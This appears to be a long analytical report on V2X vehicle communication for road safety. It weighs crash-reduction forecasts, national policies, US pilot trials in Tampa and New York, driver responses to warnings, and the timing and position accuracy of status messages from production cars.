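Feifel and colleagues at Continental make the most optimistic forecast. They estimate that driver assistance with V2X will "address" 88% of fatal crashes between vehicles 15 years after mass introduction, and 98% after 30 years. For crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the figures are 78% and 89%.

Their calculation removes crashes in stages:

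1. Every car has driver assistance with on-board sensors, which prevents about 50% of crashes between vehicles.
2. Status messages cover a fraction p² of the remaining crashes.
3. Shared detections from other vehicles have a coverage of 0.6 × p², where 0.6 is the assumed chance that another vehicle is present and detects the hazard.
4. Roadside units at junctions have a coverage of p times the share of junctions that have one. This share rises to at most 60% over 30 years, with a bonus in the early years because the busiest junctions come first.

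The stages overlap, so Feifel and colleagues count each crash only once. The first stage, which they don't classify as V2X, accounts for more than half of the 88%.

The equipped share assumed in the forecast can be calculated from its figures for the United States. In year 15, on-board sensors address crashes that cause 6,700 deaths a year, and the remaining crashes cause about as many. Status messages address 3,800 of those remaining deaths, or 57%, so the equipped share p must be about 75%. The same calculation gives about 23% in year 6 and 98% in year 30. The forecast that 98% of crashes will be addressed in year 30 therefore mostly reflects the assumption that almost every car will have a radio.

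Feifel and colleagues based this uptake on a rule proposed by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, that would have required V2V in new cars. According to Kenney, the proposal ended in 2017. No other country has a comparable rule in force, so the 15-year period has not started anywhere.

A crash counts as "addressed" by V2X if the ego vehicle would have had information about the other road user, even if the crash would still have happened. Feifel and colleagues state that the number of crashes prevented depends on how the driver or car uses this information. But their 50% for on-board sensors is an estimate of crashes prevented. The 88% therefore adds 50 points of prevented crashes to 38 points of crashes in which a message was available. If half of those messages led the driver or car to brake in time, the total would be 69%, and V2X would account for 19 points. The real fraction could be higher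 or lower, and the forecast does not account for late or inaccurate messages.

The US Department of Transportation's *Mathematical Models Forecast Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Enhanced Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) puts the 88% in its heading and calls the figures for pedestrians and cyclists "crash reduction potential", but omits Feifel and colleagues' warning about these figures.

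A European projection does estimate deaths avoided, and its numbers are much lower. According to the US Department of Transportation's *European Study on Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems (C-ITS) Estimated a Safety Benefit* (2023), V2X could prevent between 3,932 and 8,774 deaths across the European Union by 2040. The higher figure assumes faster deployment and retrofitting. Feifel and colleagues estimate that 3,500 deaths would be addressed over 30 years in Germany alone, almost as many as the lower estimate for the whole Union. Part of the gap arises because not every death addressed would be avoided. The European study also considered only two uses of V2X, safety at signalled junctions and the protection of pedestrians and cyclists.

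The European study also compared three types of radio link. By 2040, the mobile network would prevent 114,066 deaths and serious injuries, direct cellular radio 90,380 and Wi-Fi-based radio 27,144. The Wi-Fi figure is probably low mainly because that option connected only vehicles and infrastructure, while direct cellular also connected other road users.

Feifel and colleagues think pedestrians and cyclists are highly unlikely to send their own messages in the foreseeable future. Nobody can require them to carry a device at all times, they would have to choose to install and use an app, and phones have limited battery life and positioning accuracy. If that is right, most of the advantage of cellular radio disappears. 5GAA members also helped develop the study's assumptions, which is another reason to give the ranking little weight.

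### Equipment and policy in late 2026

Europe has the most equipped vehicles, more than 2.5 million, but the European Union alone has roughly 250 million cars. The equipped share is therefore around 1%, as in the first row of the table above. The chance that two cars meeting at random can exchange status messages is about one in 10,000.

Volkswagen has produced more than two million V2X-equipped vehicles under the name Car2X. The equipment is standard in one current model, the ID.7, and optional in eight others. The main user must also activate it in the car's menu, so fewer vehicles use it than Volkswagen has produced. Other makers are also introducing V2X. *New Volvo connected car tech can warn other cars of pedestrians, roadworks* (Jervis, 2026) reported in August that electric Volvo models can inform other drivers of hazards.

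European rules don't require carmakers to fit V2X, but Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their European safety ratings, now offers a small incentive for sharing data on local hazards. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) awards a car 0.15 points for each type of hazard it can report and 0.15 for each type it can receive and show to the driver. A car can earn up to 2.5 points using either a cloud service or direct radio, and up to 3 using both.

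Euro NCAP (2025) scores each of its four stages of safety out of 100, and a carmaker that already uses the cloud gains at most half a point by adding a radio, which is unlikely to justify the radio's cost. In effect, Euro NCAP rewards the warnings that work when few road users are equipped. Its list of hazards includes roadworks, breakdowns, traffic jams and bad weather, but not a car approaching a blind crossing or a pedestrian behind a van.

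The **United States** has no mandate either, and its radio rules have changed twice. Kenney recounts that the Federal Communications Commission gave 45 of the 75 MHz reserved for V2X to ordinary Wi-Fi in 2020, then completed the switch from Wi-Fi-based V2X to 4G-based C-V2X in 2024. Toyota announced in 2018 that it would deploy the older radio, but paused a year later because of regulatory uncertainty and divisions among carmakers. The country now has thousands of roadside units but few equipped vehicles. The Department of Transportation's 2024 plan aimed for V2X at 20% of intersections and from two carmakers by 2028, rising to 75% of intersections and six carmakers by 2036. Kenney notes that the department intends to update the plan.

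**India** may overtake both. On 10 June 2026, the government exempted C-V2X units in vehicles from licensing in the 5875–5905 MHz band. The rules in The Gazette of India (2026) allow this on a "non-interference, non-protection" basis, so a car's radio must not disturb licensed systems and has no right to protection from interference, which is a weak position for a safety system. Roadside units will still need authorisation, according to the industry body IAFI (2026), and the government is holding the next 20 MHz in reserve. The telecoms regulator, TRAI (2026), had already opened a consultation on wider V2X rules in April.

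In August 2026, India's transport ministry went further and proposed a mandate, which is still a draft (NDTV, *How New Vehicles Will Get Crash Warnings With V2V Technology From 2028*). Vehicles with V2V made from 1 October 2027 would have to meet a new standard, AIS-230. A year later, V2V would become compulsory in two- and three-wheelers, passenger vehicles and goods vehicles (categories L, M and N), so motorcyclists would have radios too (IANS, *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions*, 2026). 5GAA (2026) supports the proposal but warns that AIS-230 is still under development, and suggests staggering the dates by type of vehicle.

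Even a strict mandate takes years to have much effect, because it applies only to new vehicles. If owners replace one-fifteenth of the fleet each year, the equipped share is 20% after three years and 67% after ten. Status messages would cover only 4% of encounters after three years and 44% after ten, because both vehicles must be equipped. 5GAA therefore wants India to clarify the rules for aftermarket units, which could be installed in vehicles already on the road.

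**China** has put more emphasis on roadside equipment. In July 2024, five ministries chose 20 cities and groups of cities for pilots that combine roadside sensors, connected vehicles and cloud computing. But Kenney counts only about 100,000 active equipped vehicles in China, which has more than 300 million cars, so even with a sensor at every crossing, direct radio would reach only about one car in 3,000.

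### The cost of incompatible radios

All of these calculations assume that equipped vehicles can receive each other's messages. If a share a has one type of radio and a share b has another, status messages cover only

a² + b²

of encounters. An equipped share of 30% that splits evenly between two types covers 4.5% of encounters instead of 9%. With three bystanders, coverage falls from 22.8% to 14.3%. More generally, an even split between n types divides the coverage from status messages by n.

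Japan and Europe use different frequencies, but this does little harm to road safety because few cars travel between them. A split within one region is more harmful because cars on the same roads can't exchange messages. General Motors began to sell cars with V2X in the United States in 2017, when the Wi-Fi-based radio was still the expected standard. Newer cars built to the 2024 rules can't communicate with those cars, so the older cars don't add to the share of vehicles equipped to work with them. Europe could develop the same problem because its regulations don't prescribe a type of radio. Euro NCAP names both ITS-G5 and C-V2X as possible channels, although a maker that departs from ITS-G5 must first contact the Euro NCAP secretariat. A car could therefore earn points for a C-V2X radio whose messages two million Volkswagens cannot receive.

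A similar problem arises when a carmaker moves from 4G-based to 5G-based C-V2X. Its new cars cannot communicate directly with its older ones unless they also carry the old radio. Buyers would then have to pay for two radios. Putting both in a roadside unit is cheaper, and the unit can translate between them because the message formats need not change. However, this works only within range of the unit and adds a little delay.

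### Roadside sensors and cloud relay

A roadside sensor removes one of the two factors in p², so where it works, a driver with a receiver benefits at once, even if nobody else has V2X. Japan already warns drivers about pedestrians this way. In the forecast by Feifel and colleagues, roadside units address more crashes than shared detections between vehicles for the first ten years. Over the first six years in the United States, status messages between vehicles address crashes that cause 600 deaths, and shared detections from vehicles and roadside units address crashes that cause another 670.

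The number of places with a sensor limits how many road users roadside units can cover. In the forecast, about 36% of US crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists happen at intersections, and at most 60% of intersections ever get a unit. Multiplying these shares gives just under 22%, close to the 21% of these road users that the forecast has roadside units covering in year 30, when almost every car has a receiver. The other 79% need an equipped bystander or the car's own sensors.

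Each sensor also needs a power supply, a data connection and regular maintenance, usually at public expense. Until many cars have receivers, most drivers who pass the sensor won't benefit from this spending. A town with a dangerous crossing might do better to connect the sensor to a flashing sign, which every driver can see.

Europe has concentrated on cheaper event warnings from fixed and mobile units. Kenney counts about 10,000 roadside units there. Volkswagen reports that Austria has them throughout its motorway network and that Germany's motorway operator has equipped more than 1,000 roadworks trailers. One trailer can warn every equipped car that approaches the roadworks, so these installations are useful even if only 1% of cars are equipped.

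A cloud service can raise the share of equipped road users faster than any direct V2X radio, because many cars already have a mobile data connection. Carmakers, service providers and road authorities exchange hazard data through the Data for Road Safety platform, so cars from different makers can warn each other's drivers about a broken-down van without sharing a radio standard. Euro NCAP uses the platform as its reference cloud, and Highways News' *DFRS and Euro NCAP join forces for safer roads in Europe* describes the two organisations' 2025 agreement.

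The drawbacks are delay and dependence on others. A report travels from the car through the mobile network to its maker's server, then to the shared platform, and then through another maker's server to the receiving car. This is fast enough for the van but perhaps not for a car at a blind crossing, and Euro NCAP requires only that the driver get the information "in due time" before reaching the hazard. In the European projection, the mobile network nevertheless brings its largest benefit in two uses that involve people and cars on a collision course, where seconds matter most. Those benefits will come only if the relay is consistently fast and pedestrians and cyclists send their positions.

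## What trials and deployments on real roads have shown

Trials are needed to show how drivers respond to V2X messages, because forecasts only estimate the number of crashes in which a message would have been available. Ideally, a trial would give warnings to half of a large group of drivers, withhold them from the other half and compare the number of crashes in each group. Several American trials have used parts of this design, but none was nearly large enough to compare crashes.

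### Why evaluators count near misses

Suppose a warning prevents 10% of one type of crash. Chance alone will make the totals in any two groups of drivers differ, so a small trial can't distinguish this effect from luck. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of crashes needed in the unwarned group is about

N = 7.85 × (1 + 0.9) / 0.1² ≈ 1,500

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the standard factor for those two percentages.

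The human drivers in IIHS's comparison with Waymo had about four reportable crashes per million miles. If a quarter of these are of the type that the warning addresses, a trial would need 1.5 billion miles of driving with the warning and the same distance without it. That is 125,000 cars in each group, each driving 12,000 miles over a year. If the warning works only when the other car also has a radio, and only one car in ten has one, the trial would need ten times as much driving.

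A trial large enough to measure an effect on road deaths is not feasible. The US Department of Transportation's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024) gives 42,795 American road deaths in 2022, roughly one per 75 million miles. At that rate, each group in the trial would have to drive more than 110 billion miles.

The largest American pilot had about 3,000 vehicles, too few to measure an effect on crashes reliably. Evaluators therefore use surrogate measures, events that happen much more often than crashes and presumably have similar causes, such as hard braking or a short time to collision. Time to collision is the distance to the other vehicle divided by the closing speed. A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s has a time to collision of four seconds.

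A 10% fall in near misses implies a 10% fall in crashes only if the near misses prevented were as dangerous as those that remain. It can also be unclear whether a change in braking is an improvement. Evaluators in New York counted extra deceleration after a warning as a benefit because it showed that drivers had responded, whereas those in Indiana counted less hard braking as a benefit because it suggested that drivers had slowed earlier. Both choices are reasonable, but a warning that makes people brake hard would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

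### Forward collision warnings in Tampa

Tampa's expressway authority fitted V2X units to volunteers' cars and displayed warnings in the rear-view mirror. The US Department of Transportation's *Before-and-After Study of Connected Vehicle Applications Reveals Mobility Benefits in Travel Time* (2021) describes a 19-month trial with more than 1,000 drivers. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to receive warnings or not, in a 2:1 ratio. Forward conflicts per vehicle fell by 9%, from 4.6 to 4.2, after adjustment for time. In May 2026, the department still included this result in its list of V2X benefits, *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology*.

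The 9% fall in conflicts is weak evidence that the warnings worked. The department's Tampa summary gives no margin of error. It also reports that conflicts involving sudden braking ahead fell from 2.2 to 1.7, while conflicts at intersections rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Anyone who attributes the falls to the warnings should also attribute some of the fivefold rise to them, but chance could easily explain all three changes. In the part of the trial that produced these figures, the system issued 64 warnings of a slow or braking vehicle ahead. Only 26 were correct, and drivers saw only eight of those, which seems too few to have cut conflicts across the fleet by 9%.

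The federal government also commissioned an independent evaluation from its Volpe transport research centre. Lam, Chupp and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Impact Assessment of THEA Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Applications*, analysed 823 vehicles from March 2019 to June 2020. They compared drivers who saw an alert with drivers who met a similar situation and saw none. This was possible because the equipment could run in a silent mode, which logged every alert but displayed nothing.

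The researchers first checked whether each alert was valid. Of 259 forward collision alerts with usable data, only 85 (33%) concerned a vehicle in the car's path, while 161 concerned one in an adjacent lane. The researchers then discarded seven valid alerts that involved no real hazard and matched the rest by speed, following distance and closing speed. This left 36 silent alerts and 27 visible ones, in 12 groups.

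Drivers who saw the alert braked after 1.1 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for drivers who did not. Average deceleration was 0.9 m/s² for those who saw it and 0.8 m/s² for those who did not. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Lam and colleagues set the effect of the warnings on crashes to zero.

The trial could easily have missed an improvement of half a second or even a full second, so it doesn't show that the warnings were useless. Only seven of the groups had data on braking times, and the spread in those groups gives a margin of error of about 1.4 seconds either way. However, the result does not fit well with the motorway simulation by Lucas-Estañ and colleagues, in which a warning cuts reaction time from 2.5 to 0.75 seconds. Tampa's unwarned drivers took about half as long as unwarned drivers in the simulation, probably because many of them could already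 see the car ahead.

Another, much larger comparison covered alerts advising drivers to slow down on a curved exit ramp where morning queues form out of sight. Lam and colleagues compared 232 silent alerts with 352 visible ones, all for drivers over the advised speed, and again found no significant difference in response. This is more worrying than the null result for forward collisions, because the sample was a reasonable size and the hazard was often hidden.

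The trial produced so little data partly because equipped cars were rarely near each other. Vehicles averaged 86.6 minutes in contact with other equipped vehicles over the 16 months, and 61% never received any alert. The pandemic then took many commuters off the roads in March 2020.

Public claims about the pilot have been far more confident. According to Mass Transit's *Tampa Hillsborough Expressway Authority concludes THEA CV Pilot project*, the pilot "prevented 21 potential pedestrian crashes" and avoided 17 potential vehicle collisions. The authority's planning director said every alert represented "a person that avoided a traffic incident". The department's 2026 list credits the system with helping to prevent 24 pedestrian crashes.

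These totals may include data from after June 2020. Up to then, Lam and colleagues found 12 pedestrian alerts, nine of them with usable data. Five of the nine were valid and one involved a potential hazard. All 12 occurred in silent mode, so drivers never saw them and they cannot have prevented a crash.

The pilot's own evaluation, *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Performance Measurement and Evaluation* (Concas, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2021), concluded that the deployment contributed to safety, although performance varied between applications. The independent evaluation is more convincing because it discarded false alerts before comparing drivers' responses in matched situations.

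### A larger trial in New York

New York City fitted about 3,000 of its fleet vehicles with V2X. From January to April 2021, all the units were silent. The city then turned on audible warnings for a treatment group, kept a control group silent, and compared how the two groups changed between the January to April period and June to September. The US Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program, System Performance Report* contains the city's own evaluation.

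The evaluators could not compare crash rates for equipped vehicles because privacy rules prevented them from linking police records to those vehicles. They instead examined rear-end crashes across the city. After they adjusted for traffic volume, crashes with injuries fell by 5.3%, which could be due to chance, and crashes with only property damage fell by 9.4%. The 3,000 equipped vehicles were a tiny part of New York's traffic, and the pandemic and the city's other safety projects affected crashes at the same time. According to the report, the equipped vehicles probably made only a marginal contribution.

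For warnings about other vehicles, the evaluators looked at events with a time to collision of under five seconds. They compared the 15th percentile, which is the value that separates the most dangerous 15% of these events from the rest. They also simulated four of the five warnings. A positive number means that drivers had more time:

| Warning | Field events | Change in the field (95% interval) | Change in simulation (95% interval) |
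|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or stopped vehicle ahead | 632 | +0.20 s (−0.03 to 0.43) | +1.60 s (−0.23 to 3.43) |
| Sudden braking ahead | 10 | −0.90 s (−1.93 to 0.14) | +1.58 s (−0.50 to 3.67) |
| Vehicle in blind spot | 15 | −0.10 s (−1.12 to 0.93) | +2.43 s (1.80 to 3.06) |
| Unsafe lane change | 15 | +0.27 s (−0.06 to 0.59) | +2.03 s (0.88 to 3.19) |
| Crossing vehicle at intersection | 29 | +2.95 s (1.78 to 4.12) | not simulated |

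All four simulated benefits are far larger than the field results. For forward collisions, which have the largest field sample, the simulated benefit is eight times the measured one. This gap is a good reason to discount benefits that appear only in simulation, although the intervals are wide and some of the gap could be noise.

The intersection result is the most encouraging for V2X because a crossing car is often hidden from view, and an extra three seconds would be a very large gain. But the 29 events came from only two months and were split among four groups (treatment and control, before and after), with about seven events in each. A few unusual encounters could have produced the result.

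Warnings based on messages from roadside units did better. After a speeding warning, drivers decelerated by an extra 0.15 m/s² and slowed to the speed limit 0.6 seconds sooner. In roadworks, they reached the limit 2.3 seconds sooner. Both effects were statistically significant. Vehicles also failed to come to a complete stop in 152 fewer cases per 1,000 red-light warnings. However, the equipment could not show whether a vehicle had run the red light, and a fault in the traffic lights' security certificates meant the comparison had only one month of data from before the warnings started.

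The US Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* reports that New York's pilot had 41% less red-light running, 46% fewer unsafe lane changes and speeds 8.75 mph lower on curves. This summary omits that the curve figure comes from 27 warnings, with no control group and a 95% interval of 1.7 to 15.8 mph. It also omits that all 27 drivers stayed above the advised 15 mph after the warning, and that the city found they decelerated less after an audible warning than after a silent one.

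### Snowplows, queue trucks and other deployments

Wyoming ran the third federal pilot, on a motorway with severe winter weather. Besides the three pilots, the US Department of Transportation lists several smaller deployments, and its *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communications* (2024) adds details about some of them:

| Site | Use of V2X | Scale | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City, Utah | Lights turn green for snowplows | Five corridors, winter 2019–20 | Other routes, previous winter | Crash rate down by up to 3.87, against 1.82 on other routes |
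| Indiana | Trucks warn of queues at motorway roadworks | 53 trucks, May 2020 to July 2022 | Queues without these trucks | About 80% less hard braking |
| Connecticut | Cloud service warns of roadside hazards | Not stated | Not stated | 80% less hard braking |
| Wyoming | Weather, roadworks and collision warnings | About 325 vehicles, January 2021 to April 2022 | Not stated | Share within 10 mph of the speed limit up from 58.9% to 66.4% |
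| Columbus, Ohio | School-zone speed warnings | 1,000 vehicles, 85 intersections | Not stated | Compliance up from 18% to 56% |
| Cleveland, Ohio | Bus drivers get pedestrian warnings | 24 buses, three intersections | Not stated | Reaction time down from 1.6 to 1.3 s |

Utah's result is the only one here based on actual crashes, but it is hard to interpret. The department's summaries don't include a unit for the 3.87 figure. It is probably crashes per million vehicle miles, which American road engineers usually use for crash rates. The summaries also omit the starting rates needed to calculate a percentage reduction. "Up to" suggests that 3.87 is the best result among the equipped routes, not the average.

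The Utah results are also limited as evidence for driving assistance because the V2X equipment did not warn drivers, so they don't show whether drivers respond to messages. The equipment requested priority for the snowplow at traffic lights. If crashes fell as a result, this was presumably because the plow cleared the road sooner. That would be a real safety benefit, and it would not require radios in other cars. A comparison of two winters also depends heavily on when and where it snowed.

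Indiana's result is closer to driving assistance. The department describes the trucks as V2X-equipped and classifies them as V2I in one publication and V2V in another. But according to the 2024 overview, the alerts went to navigation systems. Ordinary navigation systems have no direct V2X radio, so the alerts almost certainly reached drivers through a cloud service over V2N links. That would explain how 53 trucks could affect general traffic in a country with very few V2X cars.

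The 80% comes from comparing queues with an equipped truck to queues without one. The truck also carried a flashing warning board, which may account for much of the difference. Traffic began slowing about 1,500 to 2,000 feet (450 to 600 metres) before the truck, where many drivers could probably see it. To isolate the effect of the digital alert, Indiana would need to compare trucks that send alerts with trucks that only display the board.

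Connecticut's cloud service produced a similar fall in hard braking. In 2024 the department said the service reduced the risk of collision by "up to 90%", and in 2026 it said 90%. It gave no number of collisions either time.

In Wyoming, drivers slowed within three seconds of a forward collision warning in 85% of cases, according to the department's summary of the three pilots. A comparison group is needed to tell how much of this was due to the warnings, because drivers usually slow down anyway when they approach a slower vehicle. In Tampa, drivers who never saw the warning still braked an average of 1.2 seconds after it was issued.

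### How drivers respond to a hazard they cannot see

Drivers can usually see the reason for a warning triggered by their car's own radar. A V2X warning is most valuable when the hazard is still hidden, so it can work only if the driver trusts it enough to act before seeing the hazard. In the earlier example of a pedestrian behind a van, a driver who waits to see the pedestrian before braking loses the whole 1.8 seconds that the message provided.

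Drivers may not come to trust these warnings through experience. If a driver slows for a warning and a crossing car stops out of sight behind a lorry, the driver may conclude that the warning was false, because a real false alarm looks the same. In Tampa, Lam and colleagues judged only 28 of 133 intersection alerts to be valid, or about one in five. Another 68 were for vehicles passing above or below the road, because the software did not account for height.

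The drivers' answers are consistent with this. In a survey of Tampa participants, the US Department of Transportation (2022) found that 39–49% of those who received forward collision warnings thought the warnings had helped them avoid a collision, but most had also received unnecessary warnings and found them distracting. Most drivers who received intersection alerts did not think the alerts helped avoid collisions. The groups were small, with 13 to 41 people for each type of warning.

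New York's drivers were less satisfied. In the city's evaluation, 72% found the alerts at least moderately distracting, while 38% thought the alerts had helped them drive more safely. Of the drivers who had heard alerts, 23% were satisfied with the technology and 39% were dissatisfied. Drivers who heard alerts more often or thought them too loud were more likely to find them distracting. The speeding warning probably made this worse, because it sounded whenever a vehicle went even slightly over the 25 mph limit. Such a warning is correct but may teach drivers to ignore the device. Only 161 drivers answered the final survey, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

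The evidence is better for warnings that give drivers plenty of time. In Wyoming, just over half of drivers slowed after a winter weather alert, and about 56% slowed or left the motorway after an alert about roadworks. The hazard was often too far away to see, but a driver loses little by slowing for ice that turns out not to be there. Without a comparison group that received no alert, though, we can't tell how many drivers would have slowed for the weather anyway.

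Urgent warnings about hidden vehicles are much harder to study in traffic. In Tampa, Lam and colleagues had brake-pedal data for only five valid intersection alerts, of which drivers saw two. Among drivers who decelerated after an intersection alert, those who saw it had a lower average peak deceleration (1.0 m/s²) than those who did not (2.9 m/s²). But one group had three drivers and the other seven, and their situations did not match, so the difference is not evidence that seeing an alert changes how hard drivers brake.

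Driving simulators avoid the shortage of data because every participant can face the same hidden hazard. One Louisiana study in the 2026 list used a hurricane scenario and found that V2V warnings increased time to collision by 15.1%. But simulator participants expect something to happen and haven't experienced months of false alarms, so their reaction times are probably close to the best that drivers could achieve with warnings on the road.

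Bus drivers in Cleveland reacted to pedestrians 0.3 seconds faster when they received warnings. At 30 km/h, a bus travels 2.5 metres in that time, which is enough to prevent some collisions. But bus drivers are professionals who pass the same crossings every day, and the result may not apply to a commuter who gets one warning a month.

### Which results involve AI

Most of the results above do not test AI. The collision warnings in Tampa and New York compare positions and speeds from status messages, which requires only a few rules, and the speeding warning compares the vehicle's speed with a limit. Utah's snowplows and the school buses in Fulton County, Georgia, which stopped 40% less often, use V2X to request a green light. These systems can fail because of bad positions or badly chosen thresholds, as Tampa's bridges show, but their results don't measure how often a neural network would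 miss a cyclist or report one who isn't there.

The department's 2026 list includes some projects that may use learned detection. In College Station, Texas, a "smart intersection" with pedestrian alerts increased people's perception of safety by up to 88%. In Colorado Springs, a system with radar, lidar and video analytics at two intersections cut traffic delay by up to 23.7%. On a campus in Indiana, automated cars with a prototype system stopped more smoothly when they detected pedestrians. The only entry the department describes as AI-based is a simulation of bus priority in Charlotte, North Carolina, in which delay fell.

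None of these is a measured effect on crashes. The list includes a 99% reduction in crashes between right-turning cars and pedestrians in California, from roadside sensors that guide both, but this figure also comes from a simulation. The list has no crash results for deployed AI cooperative perception, and it covers only American projects, mainly on city streets.

Even if a system worked well, its effect on crashes would be difficult to detect. Suppose that AI-equipped roadside units prevent half of the pedestrian crashes involving cars that can receive their messages, but only 1% of cars can. Total pedestrian crashes at those intersections would then fall by 0.5%. By the formula above, detecting this drop would take more than 600,000 crashes in the comparison group. Evaluators would need far fewer if they knew which cars in the crash records had receivers, but New York's privacy rules made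 that information unavailable.

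## Late, lost and inaccurate status messages

A rule that compares arrival times, like those behind the collision warnings in Tampa and New York, works only if the positions and speeds it receives are recent and accurate. Some status messages are out of date or inaccurate, and some never arrive.

### When a car sends a message

European cars don't send status messages at a fixed rate. Under ETSI's *TS 103 900* (2025), a car compares its current state with its last message at least every 100 milliseconds. It sends a new message if any of these has changed enough:

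- its position, by more than 4 metres
- its heading, by more than 4 degrees
- its speed, by more than 0.5 m/s

The car sends a message after one second even if nothing has changed enough to trigger one sooner. After a manoeuvre, it keeps sending at the faster rate for up to three more messages.

A car travelling at a steady 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) has moved 2.8 metres 0.2 seconds after its last message, so it sends nothing. At the next check, at 0.3 seconds, it has moved 4.2 metres and sends a message. Just before that message arrives, the receiver's latest position for the car is 4.2 metres out of date. If the message is lost, the gap grows to 8.3 metres, almost two car lengths, before the next one arrives.

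A car waiting at a side road sends only one message a second, but if it pulls away at 2 m/s², its speed changes by 0.5 m/s within 0.25 seconds, which triggers a new message.

For *CAMASA* (2026), Iandolo, Savarese and colleagues collected more than 40 million status messages from production cars, mostly Volkswagens, that passed roadside units in Modena. The average interval between messages was about 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres. Some of the longer intervals may be due to lost messages, but slow city traffic would also produce them, and the roadside units recorded only the messages they received.

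### Filling the gaps

A receiver doesn't have to treat the car as if it were still at its last reported position. The simplest method is to assume constant speed and direction:

predicted position = last position + speed × time since the message

For a car that really does keep its speed and direction, this is correct however old the message is, so 8.3 metres of movement need not mean any error at all. If the car has accelerated or braked at a rate a for t seconds since its last message, the prediction is wrong by

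½ × a × t²

In a bend, the same formula gives roughly how far the car has moved sideways from the predicted straight line, where a is the sideways acceleration.

| Time since last message | Error if the car brakes at 7 m/s² | Error if it turns at 30 km/h (20 m radius) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.04 m | 0.02 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.3 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.6 s | 1.3 m | 0.6 m |
| 1.0 s | 3.5 m | 1.7 m |

ETSI's rules keep these errors small as long as messages get through. A car braking at 7 m/s² sends a message every 0.1 seconds, so the receiver has to miss about ten in a row before the error reaches 3.5 metres. Independent losses would almost never produce a run that long, but a building between the two cars easily could.

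In that case, the receiver places the braking car too far forward, which at worst causes a needless warning. A more refined receiver also uses the acceleration in the message, which can cause a more dangerous error. Suppose a car at 10 m/s is braking at 3 m/s² for a stop line when its driver decides to go after all. Until a new message arrives, the receiver predicts that the car will stop within 17 metres, so it may not warn that the car is about to cross.

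A learned model might predict such changes better. *CAMNet* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts vehicles' paths from status messages recorded in Modena. Its developers discarded messages that lacked a position, speed or heading, and filled gaps of under a second by interpolating between the messages before and after. A car on the road can fill past gaps this way, but not the gap since the latest message, because the next message has not arrived.

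A car may also change its identifier while moving, under privacy rules meant to prevent long-term tracking. The receiver then has to recognize that the "new" car is the old one. Iandolo and colleagues matched identifiers by time and distance, but left out parts of the ring road where fast, dense traffic made the matching unreliable. A receiver that fails to match the identifiers could briefly track one car as two.

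### Measured errors in production cars

The examples so far assume that each message is correct when the car sends it. Bauder, Festag and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Data accuracy in Vehicle-to-X cooperative awareness messages*, using the first V2X cars sold in Europe, the Volkswagen Golf 8, ID.3 and ID.4. They mainly wanted to know whether investigators could use the messages to reconstruct crashes, but errors in the messages also matter for preventing crashes.

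The researchers fitted each car with a reference system accurate to about a centimetre and compared its readings with the messages the car sent. They ran each test three times, most of them on a track in Ingolstadt and the faster ones on a nearby motorway. The cars sent messages at roughly the rates ETSI's rules imply, mostly five a second between 80 and 130 km/h and ten a second under full braking.

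The table gives the median errors, averaged over the three cars. Longitudinal errors are along the car's direction of travel and lateral errors are to the side.

| Manoeuvre | Speed | Heading | Longitudinal position | Lateral position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | not tested | 0.26° | 0.64 m | 1.02 m |
| Constant speed | 0.33 km/h | 0.10° | 2.03 m | 0.29 m |
| Full acceleration | 2.98 km/h | 0.13° | 2.46 m | 0.79 m |
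| Full braking | 8.88 km/h | 0.04° | 2.35 m | 1.12 m |
| Curves | 0.27 km/h | 1.94° | 0.54 m | 1.05 m |

ETSI's application standards require positions accurate to within 1 metre for warnings about vehicles ahead or oncoming vehicles, and within 2 metres for warnings at intersections. The median longitudinal error exceeded both limits at constant speed, under full acceleration and under full braking, though at constant speed it exceeded the 2-metre limit by only 3 centimetres. The lateral error was always within 2 metres, and was close to or below 1 metre.

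These medians understate the typical error because they are calculated from signed errors. A car whose reported position is 3 metres too far forward half the time and 3 metres too far back the other half could have a median error near zero. At constant speed, half of the longitudinal errors were more than about 2.2 metres from the median.

How much a 2-metre position error matters depends on the warning. At 50 km/h, it shifts the estimated arrival time by 0.14 seconds, which is small if the system warns whenever two cars would arrive within a second of each other. But in 5GAA's model of a cyclist who runs a red light, an error of this size nearly halves the time available to receive a message.

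Speed and heading were very accurate in steady driving but much less so in the manoeuvres that often precede a crash. Under full braking, the median speed error was 4.2 km/h for the ID.4 and 17.1 km/h for the Golf. In the tightest, fastest turns, the median heading error was almost 6 to 9 degrees. If a receiver used that heading to project the car's position 25 metres ahead in a straight line, the result would be 2.6 to 3.9 metres too far to one side, enough to place the car in the wrong lane.

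Bauder and colleagues attribute the position errors to the limits of ordinary satellite positioning, but the longitudinal error also grew with speed in all three cars, which satellite errors alone would not explain. One possible cause is a small mismatch between a position and its time stamp. A mismatch of 50 milliseconds would produce an error of 0.4 metres at 30 km/h and 1.8 metres at 130 km/h. ETSI requires the time stamp to give the moment when the car determined its position, so if a mismatch is the cause, better software might remove much of the error.

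The receiver could allow for these errors if it knew how large they were. The message format has an accuracy field for each value, but the test cars filled in only the one for heading. Even that field was misleading in tight turns, where the stated accuracy improved with speed while the real accuracy got worse.

The European industry now has stricter rules on this. The *Vehicle C-ITS station profile* (2026), from the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium of carmakers, suppliers and other members, does not allow a car to fill in some of the main accuracy fields and mark others as unavailable. But the consortium intends its accuracy requirements for "regular driving dynamics", which it defines to exclude braking at 2.4 m/s² or harder. An emergency stop is about three times as hard as that, so the stated accuracy may be least reliable during the kind of braking that other drivers most need to be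 warned about.

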